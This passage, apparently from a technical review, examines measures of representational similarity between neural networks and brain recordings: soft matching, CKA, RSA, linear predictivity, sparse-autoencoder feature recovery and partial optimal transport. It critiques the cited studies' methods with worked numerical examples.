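Khosla and Williams suspected that linear predictivity was too permissive to distinguish between models. They compared four ImageNet classifiers with the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams of high-level visual cortex. Neuroscientists traditionally associate the ventral stream with object recognition, and the other two with functions such as guiding movement, recognising actions and social perception. Networks trained to classify objects should therefore resemble the ventral stream most.

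ResNet50 and AlexNet are convolutional networks, ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the fourth classifier is a hybrid that passes ResNet50's feature maps to a transformer. Khosla and Williams recorded the activations of each model's penultimate layer for the 1,000 shared photographs and compared them with the responses of four participants. For linear predictivity, they fitted a regularised regression on 70% of the photographs, chose the penalty's strength using another 10% and tested the predictions on the remaining 20%.

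Linear predictivity was similar for all four models and did not distinguish the three streams. Soft matching scores, however, showed that the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and that all four models matched the ventral stream better than the other two streams.

These results match what neuroscientists expected, but that doesn't validate the measure, since the expectation might be wrong. The architectural result may also reflect differences in layer width and response sign, which can both affect a soft matching score. In the standard designs, the penultimate layers of ResNet50 and AlexNet have 2,048 and 4,096 units with non-negative responses, while those of the two transformers have 768 units whose responses can be positive or negative. The difference between the streams is harder to attribute to width or sign, because it appeared within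 each model. Noisier recordings from the dorsal and lateral streams would lower their scores, but they should have lowered linear predictivity as well.

### Thirty-five models in six families

Wu and colleagues systematically tested how well similarity measures separate models. They divided 35 models trained on ImageNet into six families: convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with or without labels, and two designs that borrow from both architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin. They reasoned that a good measure should give higher scores to two models from the same family than to two from different families.

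Their main statistic is d-prime, which divides the gap between the two average scores by the typical spread of the scores:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between)).

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the scores within or between families. If same-family pairs average 0.8, different-family pairs average 0.5 and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 3. Averages of 0.83 and 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01 also give a d′ of 3. A measure whose scores all lie close together can therefore have a high d′.

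The table gives the average over pairs of families for ImageNet photographs. Three other image collections produced similar patterns.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation (approximately) | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Reordering of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Any invertible linear map of the predicting network | 2.09 |

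Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units that correlate best between two networks, did worse still, at 1.55 and 1.02.

Soft matching, Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity all fit a map from one network to the other, and soft matching, the strictest of the three, separated the families best. But RSA and linear CKA did slightly better than soft matching even though they ignore rotation, so strictness alone doesn't explain separation. Linear CKA and Procrustes alignment ignore the same rotations, yet their separation values differ by almost 1, so the difference must come from how they score agreement. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which responses vary most, whereas Wu and colleagues' Procrustes score is an average correlation that counts every unit equally.

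Wu and colleagues then combined the measures using similarity network fusion, which biologists developed to combine several kinds of molecular data. Each measure defines a graph that links similar models. The algorithm repeatedly replaces each graph with an average of the others, taken over each model's five nearest neighbours, and then averages all the graphs. The fused scores reached a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of RSA.

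Some of this gain may come from smoothing. An update replaces the similarity of two models with a weighted average over up to 25 pairs of their neighbours. If the neighbours all belonged to the right families, had equal weights and differed only by independent errors, one update would divide the spread by five and multiply d′ by five, even if every graph came from the same measure. Wu and colleagues also tried a plain average of the measures, which separated the families less well but does not smooth over neighbours. Applying the same updates to a single measure would show how much the combination itself adds.

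They repeated the test with ten visual regions from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, grouping by region instead of model family. They left out comparisons between regions of the same person, because fMRI blurs signals across space and makes those regions look more similar than they are. RSA, CKA and soft matching again separated the groups better than the more flexible maps. The fused scores had a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. In a shorter companion paper, *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025), the early visual areas V1 to V4 fell into one large cluster based on the fused scores, and the ventral, dorsal and lateral regions fell into another.

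### Separation can reward the wrong differences

A measure can separate two families of models by responding to a difference unrelated to how they represent images. For example, the final features of a standard ResNet are never negative, but those of a vision transformer can be, so checking for negative values would separate the two perfectly. Brain regions are a better benchmark in this respect because anatomy and function give independent reasons to expect them to differ. Even for brain regions, though, we can't tell from a high d′ which difference produced it.

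Accurate prediction is an imperfect criterion too. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* opens with a case where the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) points out that accurate prediction is enough for applications such as brain–computer interfaces, but that researchers in basic science often assume the more predictive network is also the better model of the mechanism.

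Thobani and colleagues propose comparing brains with each other to decide how strict a comparison between models and brains should be. They look for the strictest set of maps that still predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then use the same set to compare models with brains. If soft matching can't align V1 in one person with V1 in another, a low score between a model and V1 is weak evidence against the model.

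They tested this idea on AlexNets with different random seeds, on 31 mice and on participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Soft matching predicted poorly in all three populations. The pooling of neurons in voxels can't be the only reason, because the mouse recordings resolved single neurons. Unrecorded neurons can't be the only reason either, because the artificial networks had none. The layers of those networks also had equal widths, so soft matching reduced to a strict pairing.

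Thobani and colleagues found that the best method for artificial networks was to invert the activation function, apply a linear map and then reapply the activation function. A seven-layer network trained to translate between subjects predicted about as well but was worse at telling different layers apart, so they don't argue for the loosest possible map. An approximate version of the best method also beat linear regression in mice. In the human data it did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

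### Two opposite results from the same brain data

Wu and colleagues found that soft matching separated brain regions better than linear regression did, and Thobani and colleagues found the reverse. They also disagree about the visual hierarchy, the order in which areas process an image. Both teams used the Natural Scenes Dataset, but their methods differed:

| | Wu and colleagues | Thobani and colleagues |
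|---|---|---|
| Regression | Ordinary least squares | Ridge regression |
| Score for soft matching | Correlation with a blend of partners | R² of averaged predictions |
| Main test of separation | d′ | Silhouette score |
| Closer fit to the visual hierarchy | Soft matching | Ridge regression |

The choice of regression probably matters for the brain data. With only 1,000 photographs and many voxels, ordinary least squares can fit the noise in the training responses, which worsens its predictions for new photographs. Ridge regression limits this overfitting. The same problem shouldn't affect Wu and colleagues' comparison of models, because the ImageNet validation set provides 50,000 photographs.

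The test of separation matters as well. The silhouette score compares a, the average dissimilarity within a group, with b, the average dissimilarity to other groups:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score, unlike d′, penalises a measure for low similarity within an area. Suppose one measure gives similarities of 0.4 within areas and 0.1 between them, and another gives 0.9 and 0.6. If the spreads are equal, both measures have the same d′, but their silhouette scores are 0.33 and 0.75, taking dissimilarity as one minus similarity. Soft matching usually gives low similarities, so the penalty affects it. Thobani and colleagues consider the penalty appropriate, because a good measure should give high similarity for the same area in two people.

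Whether they are right depends on what differs between the two people. If the tuning of their units differs, a low score is accurate. If both brains carry the same features in different mixtures, the low score is still accurate about units but misses what the areas have in common. But flexible maps don't always get higher silhouette scores. For Wu and colleagues' models, the score was 0.56 for RSA, 0.30 for soft matching and 0.14 for linear predictivity.

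### Predicting in both directions

Thobani and colleagues suggest that another reason different models get similar scores is that most studies predict the brain from the model, but not the reverse. Suppose a brain area contains two uncorrelated signals. One model has a copy of each signal, and another has both copies plus two unrelated units. Linear regression predicts the brain perfectly from either model. In the other direction, the brain explains all the variance of the first model's units but only half of the second's. The average over both directions is 1 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. The soft matching scores are 1 and 0.5, because soft matching must also match the extra units to signals in the brain.

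Repeating Khosla and Williams's comparison of four models with ridge regression in both directions showed larger differences between the models than soft matching had. The same was true for networks trained to arrange their units in a spatial map, as the cortex does. Scores for predicting the brain barely distinguished these networks from networks without a map, but scores for predicting the networks from the brain did distinguish them. Like soft matching, the two-way scores favoured the networks with a moderate spatial constraint.

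A larger gap between models isn't necessarily more accurate, because predicting a model from fMRI penalises it for features the scanner can't resolve as well as for features the brain lacks. Thobani and colleagues divide the variance explained in each voxel by that voxel's noise ceiling, but they don't correct for noise in the voxels used as predictors. In mice, the methods separated models about equally well after averaging the two directions.

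Soni, Srivastava, Kording and Khosla (2024, revised 2026) examined how much the choice of similarity measure matters in *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure*. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites their work as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently. Published findings diverge, for example, on how brain similarity relates to a model's power. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, scores on the Brain-Score benchmark rise with ImageNet accuracy before levelling off, while a study using RSA found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. The measure was not the only difference between those studies.

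Some findings do hold when the measure changes. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the dimensions of a network's activity that recur in other networks are also the ones most similar to the brain. This was true under ridge regression, unregularised regression and one-to-one matching. Williams, who co-developed soft matching, recommends in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that neuroscientists report several measures. He distinguishes prediction, which shows that one system has the information needed to reconstruct another, from geometric similarity, which shows that both organise the information in the same way.

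### What a match with a voxel means

A voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset is a cube 1.8 millimetres wide that contains on the order of hundreds of thousands of neurons. A match between a model unit and a voxel is therefore weak evidence of how any one neuron responds. If a voxel's signal were the average of K uncorrelated, equally variable neurons, its correlation with each of them would be 1/√K, or 0.1 for only 100 neurons.

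Voxels carry a usable signal because neighbouring neurons often have similar tuning. If every pair of neurons in a large voxel has a correlation of ρ, each neuron's correlation with their average is about √ρ, or 0.32 when ρ = 0.1. The voxel mostly reflects what its neurons have in common, and a model unit can match it closely without resembling any of them. The theorem that links linear and unit-level alignment doesn't rule this out, because it applies to single units with their own nonlinearity.

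The boundaries between voxels are also arbitrary. Shifting the scanner's grid by half a voxel would pool different neurons and change every voxel's tuning curve. The change should be small where tuning varies slowly across the cortex and larger where it varies within a millimetre or two. Soft matching between a model and fMRI data therefore depends on how the brain arranges its neurons in space as well as on how they respond.

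Soft matching divides mass equally among a model's units and equally among a scan's voxels, so a feature's mass in the scan depends on how much cortex responds to it. Suppose 10% of the voxels in a region respond to faces, but only 2% of a model's units do. Then at most a fifth of the face voxels' mass can go to the model's face units. The rest has to go to units that respond to something else, even if the face units have exactly the right tuning.

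## Networks that mix the same features differently

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a car" or "is written in French". Features need not correspond one to one with units, because one unit can respond to several unrelated features. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a second network represents cats and cars in two separate units, unit matching makes the networks look different even though both represent the same features.

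### More features than units

The best-known explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer of 64 units has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 200 features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

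In the smallest case of superposition, one unit stores two features by responding with f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. The positive part of the response recovers f₁ and the negative part recovers f₂, except when both are active. As the features become rarer, the share of variance lost this way approaches zero. A linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey such results in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that units with mixed responses don't prove superposition. If a layer has as many units as features, rotating the feature directions away from the unit axes is enough to make every unit respond to several features.

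A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from a layer's responses r to one input. In a common design, it computes

c = TopK(W_enc r + b_enc), r̂ = W_dec c + b_dec.

The list c is longer than r. Its entries are called latents, and the full set of latents is called a dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction r̂ as close to r as possible. Each latent has a tuning curve, so soft matching can compare two dictionaries the same way it compares two layers.

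### How mixing lowers the score

Longon, Klindt and Khosla worked out the effect of mixing on unit matching in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They assume that two networks represent the same features, whose tuning curves are uncorrelated, centred and of length 1. If these curves are the columns of Z, the two networks' responses are X = ZA and Y = ZB, where each column of A or B lists how much of each feature goes into one unit. Since ZᵀZ is the identity matrix, the correlations between normalised units are

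XᵀY = AᵀZᵀZB = AᵀB.

The score therefore depends entirely on how the two networks mix the features.

Suppose a unit in one network has the tuning curve z₁ of a single feature, and a unit in the other network mixes z₁, z₂ and z₃ equally. The sum of three uncorrelated curves of length 1 has length √3, so the mixed unit's normalised curve is (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/√3. Its correlation with z₁ is 1/√3, or 0.58. For an equal mixture of n features, the correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten.

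The same factor can apply to a whole layer. If one network has six single-feature units and the other has two units that each mix three of the features, the best plan sends each mixed unit the mass of the three units that carry its features. The score is only 0.58 even though every unit is matched correctly.

Two networks can also mix the same number of features per unit and still match badly. Longon and colleagues give the example of one network that groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and another that shifts the grouping by one. With six features and three units in each network, the correlations are:

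| | (2, 3) | (4, 5) | (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (5, 6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No pairing scores above 0.5. More flexible linear comparisons do no better here, since a weighted sum of the first network's units explains at most half the variance of any unit in the second, and linear CKA is also 0.5. A linear map can't recover all six features from three units, and the two networks lose different information about them. If the networks differed only by a rotation of the axes, CKA would be 1.

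### When recovering the features would restore a score of 1

If a sparse recovery method extracted exactly the same features from both networks, the recovered features would match perfectly once reordered. Longon and colleagues state conditions under which this happens. Both networks must represent the same features, each input may activate at most K of them, and the recovery method must be exact. The mixing must also have the restricted isometry property, which means that

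(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Aᵀf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for every sparse list of feature values f, with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The layer must, in other words, nearly preserve the length of every sparse combination of features.

Longon and colleagues state this condition for combinations of up to K features, but it has to hold for up to 2K, because telling two combinations apart depends on their difference, which can involve up to 2K features. In the shifted groupings, for example, features 1 and 2 enter the first network only through their sum, so no method can tell which of them was active, even if only one feature is ever active at a time. Features are recoverable only if each has its own pattern of weights across the units. The conditions also allow a feature to be recovered with its sign reversed, which would give a correlation of −1 and lower the score. Latents that are never negative avoid this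 problem.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder applies one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, whereas exact recovery methods usually solve an optimisation problem for each input. According to Shi and colleagues, such optimisation can succeed when the width is roughly proportional to the number of active features, but a purely linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to the square of that number. An autoencoder could therefore miss features that are recoverable under the theory.

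### Toy networks with 64 known features

Longon and colleagues tested the argument on small networks whose features they knew. They generated about 10 million inputs, each a list of 64 feature values. Every feature had a 10% chance of taking a random value between 0 and 1, and was otherwise 0. They trained networks with 8, 16 or 32 ReLU units to compress each list and reconstruct it. Errors on the first feature counted about nine times as much as errors on the last, so a narrow network has the lowest weighted error when it drops the features at the end.

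For each width, they trained two networks from different random seeds and read from the weights which features each unit combined, considering only features that both networks represented well. For almost every unit, these weights had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network, so the networks did store the same features in different mixtures.

They next trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on each network, deleted the latents that never fired, and matched the rest on inputs held out from training. For networks with 16 or 32 units, the soft matching score was much higher for latents than for units. The latents' score approached 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features.

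With 8 units, the score fell. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two networks had too few features in common. That would explain a low score, but not obviously a drop. For example, a unit that mixes features 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.5 with a unit that mixes features 1 and 3. If the autoencoders recovered these features perfectly, one of the two latents in each network would have a counterpart, and the score would again be 0.5. The drop may come partly from the autoencoders, which had 64 latents even for networks that probably represented far fewer features.

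Wider and sparser responses could raise a matching score by themselves. As a control, Longon and colleagues matched an autoencoder with random weights on one network against the trained autoencoder on the other. This accounts for width and sparsity, but not for any similarity that training might create between the two autoencoders.

### Image classifiers and brain recordings

Nobody knows the true features of an ImageNet classifier, so for these networks Longon and colleagues could only check whether feature recovery raised the score. They trained pairs of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 networks from different seeds, fitted autoencoders to an intermediate and a deep layer of each, and matched the latents on 50,000 validation photographs. They again deleted latents that never fired, up to about 3% of the total. This can leave two dictionaries with slightly different numbers of latents, so even comparing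 networks of the same design may require soft matching.

In ViT-B/16 the score rose at both layers, and more at the deep one. In ResNet50 it rose at the deep layer but fell at the intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate features are simpler and already fairly separate, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors lower the score more than further separation raises it.

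They caution that they can't inspect how real networks arrange their features, and that an autoencoder might construct new representations instead of undoing superposition. The ViT result also has a simpler possible explanation. The recordings came from the output of the feed-forward blocks, which is added directly to the residual stream, and Yamins and Nayebi's theory gives no reason to expect privileged axes there. If the axes are arbitrary, autoencoders could raise the score by finding the same feature directions in two rotated copies of one representation, even without superposition. Reporting CKA for the original units would help distinguish the two explanations, since a rotation leaves CKA unchanged.

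Linear regression can remix features, so only the predicting network needs an autoencoder. With the shifted groupings, the first network's units explain half the variance of each unit in the second, while the six features would explain all of it. In most of the toy networks and classifiers, latents predicted the other network's units better than units did. But predicting latents from latents did worse than predicting units from units in every case except the 32-unit toy networks. Longon and colleagues think this is because the errors of the two autoencoders add up. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on pairs of models and found that successfully translating one model's representations into the other's did not reliably make the features match one to one.

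Longon and colleagues also predicted the responses of the high-level ventral stream in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Using latents instead of units improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16 in one participant, and the patterns were similar in the other three. The researchers had too little voxel data to train reliable autoencoders for the brain, so they could not test whether individual features match.

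### Dictionaries of different sizes

Matching latents instead of units brings back the problem of unequal widths, because researchers choose each dictionary's size, which affects what its latents represent. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that splits into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. Latents can also combine. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might have nine for combinations such as "blue square". The larger dictionary then represents each coloured shape more sparsely, with one active latent instead of two.

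Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They called a latent in the larger dictionary novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller one. They linked each of the other latents to all the latents in the smaller dictionary that met the threshold, then swapped whole linked groups between dictionaries. Adding the novel latents to the smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions on average, so it had missed some information altogether. The groups can include any number of latents from each dictionary, so they can represent both splitting and combining. But they depend on the threshold, and they don't divide a latent's weight among its counterparts as a transport plan does.

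No published study appears to have used soft matching on dictionaries of deliberately different sizes. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport only to measure the distance between two latents, based on the contexts that activate them, and then matches each latent with its nearest neighbour. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by computing a transport plan between whole dictionaries, but it gives each latent a mass proportional to its energy (its average squared activation) instead of equal mass. Its experiments compare dictionaries of equal size, but it also analyses a split feature mathematically.

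An example shows what the choice of masses does. Suppose a small dictionary has a base64 latent and a French latent with equal energy. A larger one has an identical French latent and three specific base64 latents, which are never active together and share the original's energy equally. One of the best plans for each choice of masses is:

| Mass sent | Letters | Digits | ASCII | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
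| Base64, equal masses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| French, equal masses | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Base64, energy masses | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| French, energy masses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With equal masses, the three specific latents must receive 3/4 of the total, but the base64 latent has only 1/2 to send, so the plan matches one of them with French. Energy masses correct this and raise the average similarity from 0.54 to 0.79. The score stays below 1 because each specific latent is active for only a third of the base64 latent's energy, which gives a cosine similarity of √(1/3), or 0.58. Splitting a latent into n equal parts therefore reduces cosine similarity by the same factor of 1/√n as mixing n features.

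Energy masses also make the result depend on the text used for the comparison. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five small dictionaries on a model trained on children's stories. The average transport cost between the dictionaries was 2.57% higher for stories about family than for stories about animals, and changes in the masses accounted for 64% of that difference.

Dictionaries of the same size trained on the same model still learn partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For the smaller model Pythia 160M, the shared fraction fell as the dictionaries grew. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average,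 a latent had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did.

These unstable latents still spanned similar subspaces from run to run. Autoencoders can therefore divide the same subspace along different axes, which is the problem they are meant to solve. Masking the unstable latents affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than masking stable ones. Soft matching gives stable and unstable latents the same mass, so a low score between two dictionaries may largely reflect latents that contribute little.

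### The case for matching neurons after all

Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up too early on single neurons in transformers' feed-forward blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons form as sparse a set of features as autoencoder latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a Qwen model on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant computational role, but some had several unrelated ones.

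Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for the mixed neurons of Inception v1 and attributes them to flaws in its architecture and to weak interpretability tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job comes from a language model in which about 7% of "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) had two related jobs and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight weak activations are given. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models and found that larger models use more neurons on each token but a smaller share of their total. A planned test of the 90% estimate has not yet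 appeared.

Under superposition, two networks with a low matching score might represent the same features and differ only in how they mix them. If most neurons instead represent a single feature, a low score would more often reflect a real difference in how the networks divide up concepts. Repeating the autoencoder experiment on neurons inside the feed-forward blocks would help to tell which is the case, because if their features are already separate, recovering them with an autoencoder should hardly raise the score.

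Soft matching compares whole neurons, so two neurons can match badly even if the positive and negative sides of each neuron's response each represent only one feature. Suppose a neuron in one network responds positively to feature 1 and negatively to feature 2, and a neuron in another responds positively to feature 1 and negatively to feature 3. Their correlation is only 0.5. Splitting every neuron into its positive and negative parts before matching would avoid this.

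Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Their estimate concerns what neurons output, whereas soft matching compares what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Although the neuron's output has a single meaning, its tuning curve combines two unrelated contexts, so a network with a separate neuron for each context would match it imperfectly.

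Differences in width matter even if every neuron represents a single feature. Cammarata trained versions of an improved Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons, not arbitrary mixtures. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has neurons for specific kinds. If n specific neurons share the general neuron's activity equally and never respond together, each has a similarity of 1/√n with it, as with a split latent. This score is as low as for a mixture of n unrelated features, but the plan is much easier to interpret because the general neuron's partners can all represent kinds of car.

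## Populations in which some units have no counterpart

Some units have no counterpart in the other network. A voxel may record mostly noise, an artificial neuron may never respond to the test images, and one network may learn a feature that the other lacks. Soft matching still has to assign all the mass of such units to units in the other network.

Kapoor and colleagues (2026) simulated the problem with populations of 120 and 190 units. In each population, 100 units had a true counterpart in the other, and the rest responded at random. A standard plan gives each unit of the wider population 1/190 of the mass, so its 90 noise units must receive 47%. The 20 noise units of the narrower population hold only 17%. At least 31% of the mass therefore has to flow from signal units to noise units, however well the true pairs match.

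### Matching only part of the mass

Partial soft matching keeps the same masses but turns the row and column sums into upper limits:

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/Nx, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/Ny, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = s.

The researcher chooses s, the total mass to match, between 0 and 1. The partial soft matching distance is the smallest value of Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ under these limits. Kapoor and colleagues mostly use one minus the correlation as the cost Cᵢⱼ, and they take no square root. At s = 1, every sum must equal its limit, which gives the standard constraints.

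Chapel, Alaya and Gasso (2020), in *Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, showed how an ordinary transport solver can find the exact answer. They add one dummy unit to each population, with mass 1 − s, to absorb whatever stays unmatched. Take network X, with three uncorrelated units, and network Z, which has a copy of each plus three unrelated units. With s = 1/2, the best plan is:

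| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | z₅ | z₆ | Dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |

Deleting the dummy row and column leaves the partial plan, in which every matched pair has a correlation of 1. In the standard plan, half the mass had to go to z₄, z₅ and z₆.

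Sending mass from any real unit to a dummy has the same cost, ξ. This adds 2ξ(1 − s) to the total cost of every permitted plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. The cost between the two dummies is set higher than 2ξ plus the largest cost between real units, so the best plan sends no mass between them. Any mass sent between the dummies would leave less room in them for mass from real units, and the plan would match more than s.

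### What the matched mass measures

Kapoor and colleagues describe s as the fraction of units that the plan matches. This is right when the widths are equal but can fail when they differ, as in the example above. With s = 1/2, the plan there matches half of Z's units but all three of X's units, using half the mass of each X unit.

The same happens in the simulation. A true pair can carry at most 1/190 of the mass, the share held by its unit in the wider population, so the 100 true pairs together carry at most 100/190, or 0.53. This is also the fraction of the wider population's units that have a counterpart. In the narrower population that fraction is 100/120, or 0.83, and setting s to 0.83 would again force 31% of the mass into false matches. In general, s gives only a lower limit on the fraction of each population's units that take part in the matching.

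The paper reports that its selection rule gave a "mass regularization parameter" of 90/190, or 0.47, and discarded the noise units. This figure is probably the unmatched mass, which would make s equal to 0.53, because 90 is the number of noise units in the wider population and the paper defines regularisation strength as 1 − s. If the figure were s, the plan would leave out a tenth of the mass that the true pairs can carry. However, the paper uses the phrase inconsistently, and in its brain comparisons it refers to s.

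Giving every unit a mass of 1 would make s easier to interpret, because setting s to 100 would then select 100 one-to-one pairs. The method of Chapel and colleagues allows this, since it also works when the two populations have different total masses. However, a network would no longer match completely with a copy of itself in which every unit is duplicated.

### Finding the elbow

Researchers rarely know in advance how many units have a counterpart. Kapoor and colleagues choose s with a heuristic called the L-curve. They compute the best plan for evenly spaced values of s, plot its cost ζ(s) against the unmatched mass 1 − s, and look for the sharpest bend. In practice they pick the value sᵢ with the largest

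|ζ(sᵢ₊₁) − 2ζ(sᵢ) + ζ(sᵢ₋₁)|.

The bend appears because the plan uses the lowest-cost matches first. If the true pairs in the simulation were exact copies and all other pairs were uncorrelated, the cost would stay at 0 until s reached 0.53 and then rise by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of mass. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the expression above is 0.074 at s = 0.5, 0.026 at s = 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, so the rule picks 0.5. A finer grid would give a value closer to 0.53.

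The rule fails if match quality declines gradually. If the cost of each additional match rises evenly from 0 to 1, then ζ(s) = s²/2 and the expression has the same value at every s, so rounding errors would determine which s is selected. Kapoor and colleagues warn of this failure and say that a selected s near either end of the range is a typical sign of it. They recommend inspecting the curve and, if it has no clear bend, reporting a summary such as the area under it.

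### Choosing between two candidate models

Partial matching reverses the result of the simulation in which standard soft matching preferred the wrong one of two candidates for a reference population of 100 units:

| | All 100 counterparts, 60 noise units | 80 counterparts, 20 other units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |
| Most mass that true pairs can carry | 0.625 | 0.8 |

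The last row follows from the widths and explains the standard result. Even with perfect counterparts and no chance correlations, the first candidate would score 0.625 and the second 0.8. The actual scores are about half as high because the true pairs were imperfect. Kapoor and colleagues built both members of a pair from the same underlying factors but drew each member's weights independently.

Partial matching ranks the candidates correctly, but its score is hard to interpret without s and both widths. The paper's formula sums correlations over the matched mass. Leaving out matches could hardly raise such a sum from 0.339 to 0.715, so the reported scores are probably averages over the matched mass. An average doesn't show how many units are shared. If every true pair were perfect and the plan kept only true pairs, both candidates would score 1, and so would a candidate with a single perfect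 counterpart. The number of shared units can be calculated from the matched mass, which gives 0.625 × 160 = 100 for the first candidate and 0.8 × 100 = 80 for the second.

### Voxels that drop out

Kapoor and colleagues also compared pairs of people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the ventral and dorsal parts of the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. As they lowered s, the remaining voxels matched better and had a higher average noise ceiling. The better matching is almost automatic, since the plan drops the worst matches first. The higher noise ceiling is more informative because the plan doesn't use the ceilings. A second pair gave the same result.

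They next pooled the voxels of two areas, matched the pool between two people, and measured precision, the share of matched voxels whose partner came from the corresponding area. As a simpler alternative, they ran standard soft matching after removing voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.3. The table gives the precision, with the share of voxels kept in brackets:

| Areas pooled | Standard | Partial | Noise-ceiling threshold |
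|---|---|---|---|
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
| V1v and V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V1d and V3d | 0.803 | 0.878 (76%) | 0.828 (92%) |
| V2v and V3v | 0.651 | 0.661 (95%) | 0.654 (86%) |
| V1v and V3v | 0.798 | 0.853 (97%) | 0.815 (90%) |
| V1v and V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 (98%) | 0.913 (91%) |
| V2v and V2d | 0.869 | 0.879 (98%) | 0.896 (87%) |
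| Average of the other seven pairs | 0.778 | 0.782 (99%) | 0.798 (89%) |

Partial matching was more precise than standard matching for all 15 pairs of areas, but the gain was large for only a few. The simple threshold beat partial matching for eight pairs and tied with it for one. These results are weaker than the paper's statement that partial matching beat both alternatives for most pairs.

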